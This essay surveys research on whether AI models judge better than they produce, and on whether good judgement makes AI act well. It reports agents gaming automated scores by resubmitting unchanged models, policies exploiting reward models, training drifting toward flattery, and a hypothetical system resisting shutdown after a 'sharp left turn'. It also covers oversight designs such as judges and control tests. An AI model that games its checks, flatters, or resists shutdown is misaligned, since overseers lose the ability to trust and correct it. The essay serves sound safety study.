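GPT-4 is long out of date, and leading models now reason at length before they answer, so the scores are only of historical interest. The weakness in judging pictures has lasted longer. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* asked 20 leading models to pick the best and worst picture from sets averaging about three pictures, and counted an answer only if it was right with the pictures in three different orders. The strongest system succeeded 26.5% of the time and human experts 68.9%. With three pictures, random guessing would succeed about once in 216 attempts, so the strongest system could judge to some extent, but far less reliably than the experts.

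### What a model gains by checking its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two abilities within one model by measuring how much its judging could improve its writing. The model writes many answers to each question and then scores them itself, and a program discards the ones with low scores. Song and colleagues define the generation–verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

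If 60% of a model's answers are correct before filtering and 64% afterwards, the gap is 4 points. A model that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. The relative gap accounts for this by dividing the gap by the share of answers that were wrong before filtering. In the example, it is 4/40, or 10%.

This measure is stricter than subtracting a writing score from a checking score. A model that makes the same mistakes in checking as in writing marks its own errors as correct, so its gap is zero even if it can check others' work well.

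Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with the amount of computation spent on pretraining, at least for some ways of asking the model for its verdict. These are some of their results for a family of models called Qwen-1.5 on school arithmetic problems:

| Weights in the model | Relative gap, immediate verdict | Relative gap, score after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6% | 0.0% |
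| 1.8 billion | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 7 billion | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 14 billion | −6.1% | 1.7% |
| 72 billion | 4.6% | 2.5% |

The smallest model gained nothing from checking its own work. This counts slightly against the idea that judging is the easier skill, since we would then expect judging to be furthest ahead in the weakest models. But a small model isn't an early stage of a large one, so the result doesn't show what happens during training. The 14-billion-weight model did worse when it filtered its answers by immediate verdicts but gained slightly when it reasoned first, so how well a model seems to judge itself can depend on how it is asked.

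Song and colleagues found practically no gap between judging and producing on questions of fact. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a novel can't identify which of its guesses is right. Davidson and colleagues count facts among the cases where judging is easier, but their yes/no questions supplied the right answer, whereas Song's models had to generate it before they could identify it.

The Sudoku result is more surprising because only the largest models gained much from checking, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Even an easy check helps only if the model can do it reliably.

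### Checking someone else's solution

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then check one another's solutions without an answer key. They recorded separately how often a checker accepted correct solutions and how often it rejected wrong ones.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the first of these figures. Checkers accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, apparently because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. To that extent, judging depended on producing, and a checker whose own solution was wrong would reject a correct one. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the checker's own solution was wrong in 39% of the cases where it had rejected a correct one.

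Checkers found it much harder to catch the mistakes of strong models than those of weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't easily explain this, because Zhou and colleagues counted only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

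Suppose a writer is right with probability a, and a checker accepts a share T of correct solutions and rejects a share N of wrong ones. Among the accepted solutions,

accuracy = aT / (aT + (1 − a)(1 − N))

The table combines the two measured rejection rates with invented values for a and T:

| Writer | Correct before checking (a) | Correct solutions accepted (T) | Wrong solutions rejected (N) | Correct after checking |
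|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 90% | 68% | 74% |
| Strong | 80% | 95% | 17% | 82% |

Checking adds 24 points for the weak writer and two for the strong one. Real models behaved similarly. On fairly easy mathematics problems, a larger Gemma model's lead over a smaller one shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

This counts against the claim that judgement is the more robust ability. An AI judge that supervises other systems will often need to catch mistakes by systems at least as capable as itself, which is where these checkers did worst. The writers had not been trained to fool the checkers, so a policy that learns to exploit a reward model adds a further problem.

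Models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9, but extra solving skill hardly helped them check hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so the checkers got only 30% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. On average, the models solved these same problems between 10% and 30% of the time, and the better checkers probably solved more. After allowing for guessing, there is little sign that the models were better at judging answers to hard mathematics problems than at solving the problems themselves.

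### Choosing between research proposals

All those problems have known answers, but problems in alignment research often don't, and developers may want AI systems to help decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defence does well in tests but fails against new kinds of attack. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. To estimate how well people would do, they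 compared that researcher's choices with the scores of researchers who hadn't been in the same discussion. The choices and scores agreed 77% of the time.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other 18, the lowest of which agreed about 41% of the time, were within the range expected from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

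Even the 60% score is weak evidence of ability, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5 probably does have some ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and extra effort helped by a similar amount when it rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort on both versions of the test.

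A score below chance could be bad luck, since the margin of error is about 10 points either way, or it could come from consistently applying the wrong standard. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it seems to have done much worse than guessing on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Researchers and models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models kept doing so. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, though that is only about three pairs. Some of the models' errors may therefore have come from not following the instructions rather than from being unable to tell which proposal was better.

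### Whether experts are a sound standard

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose clearly above chance, but only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. TASTE therefore covers only the minority of comparisons on which experts can agree.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, originality and ease. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about what works, but not those about how much originality should count, and nobody carried out the proposals.

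Random mistakes by the experts can't excuse the models, though. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the researcher who supplied the answer and the researchers who checked it each pick it with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

and q is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score 87% on the test, and a score of 60% would mean picking the better one about 64% of the time. Correcting for such mistakes raises the model's score by only four points.

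Agreement between researchers can't reveal mistakes that experts share. If the whole field overrates a fashionable technique, two researchers can agree perfectly and both be wrong, and a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss.

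The conditions also favoured the people. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, while each model worked alone. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The creator also thought a good reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from imitating such a discussion. That may be right, but extra thinking reliably helped only Fable 5.

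Other researchers have used different standards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals with the soundness scores conference reviewers had given them. Reviewers are experts too, so they may share the same blind spots. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had models write proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's stated opinion, but it rewards predicting what researchers will do, which may not be what they should do.

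### Research with a score to aim at

AI systems have done much better at research when a program could score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to make small language models less prone to faults such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had done no better than guessing on TASTE.

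An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five tests of the fault. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours and see other agents' results. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven.

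Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The researchers supplied 30 ideas, or just over four for each fault. Even if the agents' ideas had been no better than the researchers', an agent would have produced the best of the roughly 154 ideas for a given fault 97% of the time, and the agents would have won on all seven faults about four times in five.

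The scoring was also hard on anyone with only one try. The score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero.

So the result shows that the agents could turn feedback into methods that worked, not that they had better ideas to begin with. For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a further test that the agents had never seen. But when agents aimed at only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents' success at producing depended heavily on an automatic judge with varied tests and good safeguards against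 cheating.

In one variation, a language model acted as an additional judge and let through only methods it considered original. The winning methods became more original. In open-ended behavioural tests, the new method did much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery. An AI judge can therefore make research more original, but on this evidence it can't be relied on to improve the results.

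*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people more fairly. The tested model decided which experiments to run, and a fixed second model wrote the code and reported the results. The eight tasks included choosing data for pretraining and fine-tuning language models. Twenty-four human experts had the same coding model and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

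Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead is probably real but could be small. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of two or more human attempts at each task, but the average of six attempts by the model. This selection favoured the people, whereas selection in Chen's study favoured the agents.

TasteVal tests judging as well as producing, because choosing the next experiment requires interpreting the last one. But the model received a score after each experiment, so a bad judgement wasted some computing time and the model could then correct course. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they say this may overstate AI's progress in research judgement generally.

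### Feedback matters more than the direction

It would be easy to conclude that current models are better at producing research than at judging it. But TASTE differs from the other two studies in more than that. It asked for judgement where nobody could score the outcome, while the agents and experimenters worked where a program could. Sorting the evidence both ways gives four cases:

| | Results are easy to verify | Results are hard to verify |
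|---|---|---|
| Judging | Good on medium and easy problems, poor at catching strong models' mistakes (Zhou and colleagues) | Near chance on safety proposals (Baig and colleagues) |
| Producing | Ahead of experts, given feedback (Chen and colleagues; Jaffe and Sherburn) | Broad directions right, concrete approaches weak (Zhong and colleagues) |

Models do worse in the right-hand column whether they judge or produce. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division within one field. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Rules for a sound study design are fairly well established, while the value of a question may not be clear for years. Developers can also train models on scored results, so models have probably had far more practice in the left-hand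 column.

Within the left-hand column, whether judging or producing has the advantage depends on how the test is set up. Judging has the advantage when the right answer is already among the options, the wrong ones are obviously wrong, or a weak writer has left visible mistakes. Producing has the advantage when many answers are acceptable, or when the producer can try repeatedly and keep whatever scores best. In that last case, a program does much of the judging, so the result partly measures the program.

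A fairer test could use the 1,601 methods that Chen's agents wrote, nearly all of which have scores. Someone could show Claude Opus 4.8 two methods for the same fault, with the scores hidden, and ask which had worked better. That would test its judgement on the kind of work it produces, against measured results instead of expert opinion. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to make such predictions, so that researchers could save slow and expensive experiments for the most promising ideas.

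## Whether good judgement would make an AI system act well

Even excellent judgement would make an AI system safe only if it affected what the system did. Millidge's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Learners acquire the ability to judge early, and it holds up well in new situations.
2. An AI system's grasp of human values is an ability of this kind.
3. That grasp can steer what the system does.
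4. So the system's alignment will generalise at least as far as its capabilities.

The experiments on children and networks give patchy support to the first step. Most of the disagreement about AI concerns the third.

The argument is appealing because people have preferences about many things they cannot do. Few people could build a nuclear weapon, but nearly everyone knows whether they want their neighbour to have one. If developers can give an AI system people's preferences at all, those preferences will already cover many things that neither the people nor the system can do yet.

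### Millidge's other reasons

Millidge expects language models to learn human values almost as a by-product, because people write about values constantly. A network that predicts advice columns, court judgments and arguments about parking has to learn what people resent and forgive. Millidge thinks language models already tell ethical from unethical conduct about as well as people do, which is plausible for everyday cases. But a network also learns from the same text what bullies and swindlers would do, so something else must determine which of these patterns it follows when it acts.

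Millidge also argues that a judge can afford to be cautious. If it is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and usually lose little. One way to do this is to collect several estimates of a plan's value and use

cautious score = average estimate − 2 × spread of the estimates

A cautious system can score a plan by averaging several estimates of its value and subtracting twice their spread. A plan with an average of 6 and a spread of 1 scores 4, while a plan with an average of 9 and a spread of 5 scores −1. This works only if the estimates disagree when they are wrong. If every estimate overrates confident, invented references, there is no spread to subtract. Caution also requires a harmless option to fall back on, and a system that controls a hospital's ventilators can't avoid risk by doing nothing.

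Another reason comes from everyday life, where far more people criticise than create. Millidge thinks few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, and that most come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to get it. The number of critics shows that criticising is easy, but it doesn't show that critics are right. Many competent people once thought asbestos and leaded petrol were improvements. Not knowing what you want also seems like a failure of judgement, so Millidge's example partly counts against the argument.

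Millidge doesn't think alignment is solved. Someone still has to decide which values a system should have. A policy trained directly against a reward model may find the model's weak spots, especially when the policy is the more powerful network. Millidge is also unsure about part of the third step, from grasping values to acting on them, and admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that partly plans ahead and partly acts on trained habits. Millidge thinks that getting such a system to plan for a given goal is easy, but that the habits are harder.

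### Understanding a goal without sharing it

Soares doesn't deny that AI systems can learn what people value. In 2022 he wrote that a language model's ability to answer moral questions as well as other questions was little evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains an AI system in many video games and finds that the system follows goals described in plain English. The system lets certain characters remove it from a game and answers moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system gains the ability to master subjects far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn". The system's skills carry over to the new subjects, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

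Soares expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning and planning, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. Training therefore tends to push systems towards general competence. But those lessons are useful for almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes the goal itself towards what people want. Better reasoning may even undermine earlier training, since a system can achieve more of almost any goal by staying switched on.

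The main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and so gave people hunger and sexual desire. People now understand genetics well enough to work out how to leave more descendants, yet they use contraception. They can judge their conduct by the standard that shaped them, but most have no wish to follow it. Similarly, some three-year-olds say other children should share half their stickers, then keep most of their own.

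Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In most species, animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes but lose it all when they die, and selection changes inherited traits only slightly each generation. Human abilities could therefore leap forward once people began passing on what they had learned. AI training keeps what a network learns by adjusting its weights directly, so the human leap is weak evidence for a similar leap in AI. This is a good objection to predictions of a sudden leap, but people who understand genetic fitness and ignore it still show that it is possible to understand something without caring about it.

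The example of human evolution has a different weakness. As Soares acknowledges, our ancestors couldn't reason about genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have made them pursue it deliberately. A language model already has some concept of honesty and harm before its developers start to shape its conduct, so training might connect its conduct to those concepts.

Soares's prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, so good results wouldn't count against the prediction. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change Soares's mind. Systems passing certain levels of capability without the turn might too, but Soares doesn't specify the levels.

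### What training rewards

The case against Millidge can be made without appealing to evolution or a sudden leap. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and general competence improves almost any score. A network can learn something useful even from a badly designed exercise, if only how to find the design's flaws. Good values improve the score only where the graders reward exactly those values, so training strengthens them in far fewer cases.

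Suppose graders approve 90% of a model's frank answers and 95% of its flattering ones, and each round of training changes the shares of frank and flattering answers in proportion to their approval rates. If 1% of answers are flattering at the start, 69% will be after 100 rounds and 99.8% after 200. This shift doesn't require any error in the model's judgement, and a model that more accurately predicts what graders will approve can flatter them more effectively.

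An agent will also usually discover its factual mistakes, but it may not discover faults in its values. If it thinks a mile is shorter than a kilometre, it will soon send a taxi too late, notice the problem and look for the cause. If it tends to flatter people, it may notice the tendency, but whether it considers this a fault depends on what it already values. If it is content to flatter people, no comparable failure will prompt it to reconsider.

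An agent that wanted to follow its developers' wishes could treat any departure from them as an ordinary mistake and correct it. But training would first have to make that desire outweigh its other desires, which is the original problem.

This objection is stronger than the evolutionary one because it gives a reason why a system that judges well might still act badly. It doesn't show that the system will act badly, since developers can notice flattery, change the graders' instructions and train again. The invented example assumes that nobody does this for 100 rounds. The danger is greatest with faults that graders can't recognise.

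### Two ways for alignment to fail

People who say that alignment fails to generalise can mean either that a system's good motives stop guiding it in unfamiliar situations, or that it never had those motives and only behaved as if it did. Two shop assistants may both go years without stealing from the till, one out of honesty and the other because of the camera. If the camera breaks, the second may start stealing without any change in motive.

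Millidge's argument is much stronger against the first worry. A system with a firm goal of helping people could use its broad understanding of their values to work out how to help in a new situation. But that understanding wouldn't protect people if the system had only learned to look helpful.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries about this despite considering most current language models fairly well aligned. Hubinger asks whether it would be better to follow the wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or those of a typical person, if each had learned more and thought longer. Hubinger finds it a close call and would probably pick Claude.

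The worry is about future models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* defines inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check. In 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand models' behaviour by reviewing it directly. Hubinger therefore accepts much of Millidge's optimism about existing models but doubts that good conduct under review proves the third step.

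Even a sincere motive could change as a system learned more. Someone devoted to kindness might decide, after years of thought, that kindness extends to insects or justifies lying to friends. An AI system doing research by itself would keep discovering options and ideas that its developers had never considered, and might reinterpret its aims in ways they would dislike. Developers could ask people for their views on each new discovery, but this would slow the system down, and the people would need to understand the discoveries well enough to have a view.

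### Giving the judge control

Millidge's side has a good reply. Developers can design a system in which a judge influences or makes the decisions, so they don't need to wait for good judgement to turn into good motives.

The usual way to use good judgement to improve a system's actions is to let a judge, such as a reward model, supply the training signal. But the policy normally runs without the reward model after training. Even if the judge can assess unfamiliar situations well, it can't help with those that arise later, so the policy's behaviour in them depends on what it learned from the judge. The policy may also have learned to exploit the judge's errors, as happened in the experiments on overoptimisation.

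Alternatively, developers can keep the judge in the finished system and have it choose among plans. A planner proposes several plans, a second network forecasts their results, and the judge scores each forecast. The system then carries out the plan whose forecast scores highest. This design guarantees the third step, because the judge's grasp of values directly guides the system's actions.

But the design has demanding requirements. The planner must propose at least one acceptable plan. The forecasts must include any harm, because the judge can't object to a side effect that they leave out. Every important action must go through the judge. The judge must also be accurate about the plans that the search favours, including those from a planner more capable than itself. Zhou and colleagues' AI checkers did worst in a similar position, when checking strong models' solutions for mistakes.

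Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that rejects 99% of the harmful ones will let one through each day. If better planning makes the flaws harder to spot and the rejection rate falls to 90%, ten will get through. The judge might still be much more robust than the planner, but that wouldn't make ten harmful actions a day acceptable. Even if step four is true and alignment keeps up with capability, that may not be enough.

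Developers must also be able to trust the judge. If they build it from a capable language model, it might recognise a bad plan and approve it anyway. A network with a narrower job may be easier to test, but separating the judge from the planner doesn't guarantee that the judge will reject the plans it recognises as bad.

### Teaching good conduct through text

If models pick up values from text, developers might improve the models' conduct by changing the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment with language models of 6.9 billion weights, in which researchers varied how much of the pretraining text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding ones about aligned AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't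 remove them.

So reading can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge, but this may not happen through judgement. A model trained on many stories about helpful AI systems may simply predict that an AI system will help, and write accordingly, without having concluded that helping is good. Stories about harmful systems can influence it in the same way.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing their specification, a written account of how a model should behave. This stage came between pretraining and the fine-tuning meant to align the model. Models given identical fine-tuning could develop different values depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

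This result partly supports both sides. The same examples of good conduct were compatible with different values, as one would expect from Soares's argument about goals. But an explanation of the intended values influenced which ones the model adopted, so developers have some way to guide the outcome.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. Training on documents about aligned AI led to different behaviour from training on documents about misaligned AI when the tests were close to the training material, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar. On more realistic tests of chat and agentic work, the two kinds of document led to about the same alignment scores.

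OpenAI describes these as early results and hopes that other versions of the method will generalise better. The results don't contradict the positive studies, which used other models and documents, but they are a reason not to assume that values learned from text will guide a model's conduct everywhere. Millidge's argument depends on the effect extending to unfamiliar situations, where it faded in OpenAI's experiment.

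### Safe conduct without human-like motives

Carlsmith (2025) questions whether an AI system has to care about human values as people do. His essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith argues that AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. His argument therefore doesn't need the strong form of the third step, in which understanding what is good leads to wanting it.

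Carlsmith compares such systems with image classifiers, which sometimes make mistakes that no person would, such as being fooled by changes to a picture that hardly affect human viewers. A classifier may still be reliable enough for its job. Likewise, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that if a tangle of strange motives produces the good behaviour of current AI systems, a similar tangle could do so in more powerful ones.

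This is a reasonable answer to the claim that anything short of human values must lead to disaster. The comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring for a system that searches through many plans, because the search may find the rare cases in which its motives lead to harm, whereas a classifier doesn't search for images it will misclassify.

Carlsmith's earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* identifies a more basic difficulty: developers can't test directly and safely whether they have succeeded. They can offer a system a fake opportunity to seize control, but it may recognise the test. If they offer a real one and the system takes it, they find out too late.
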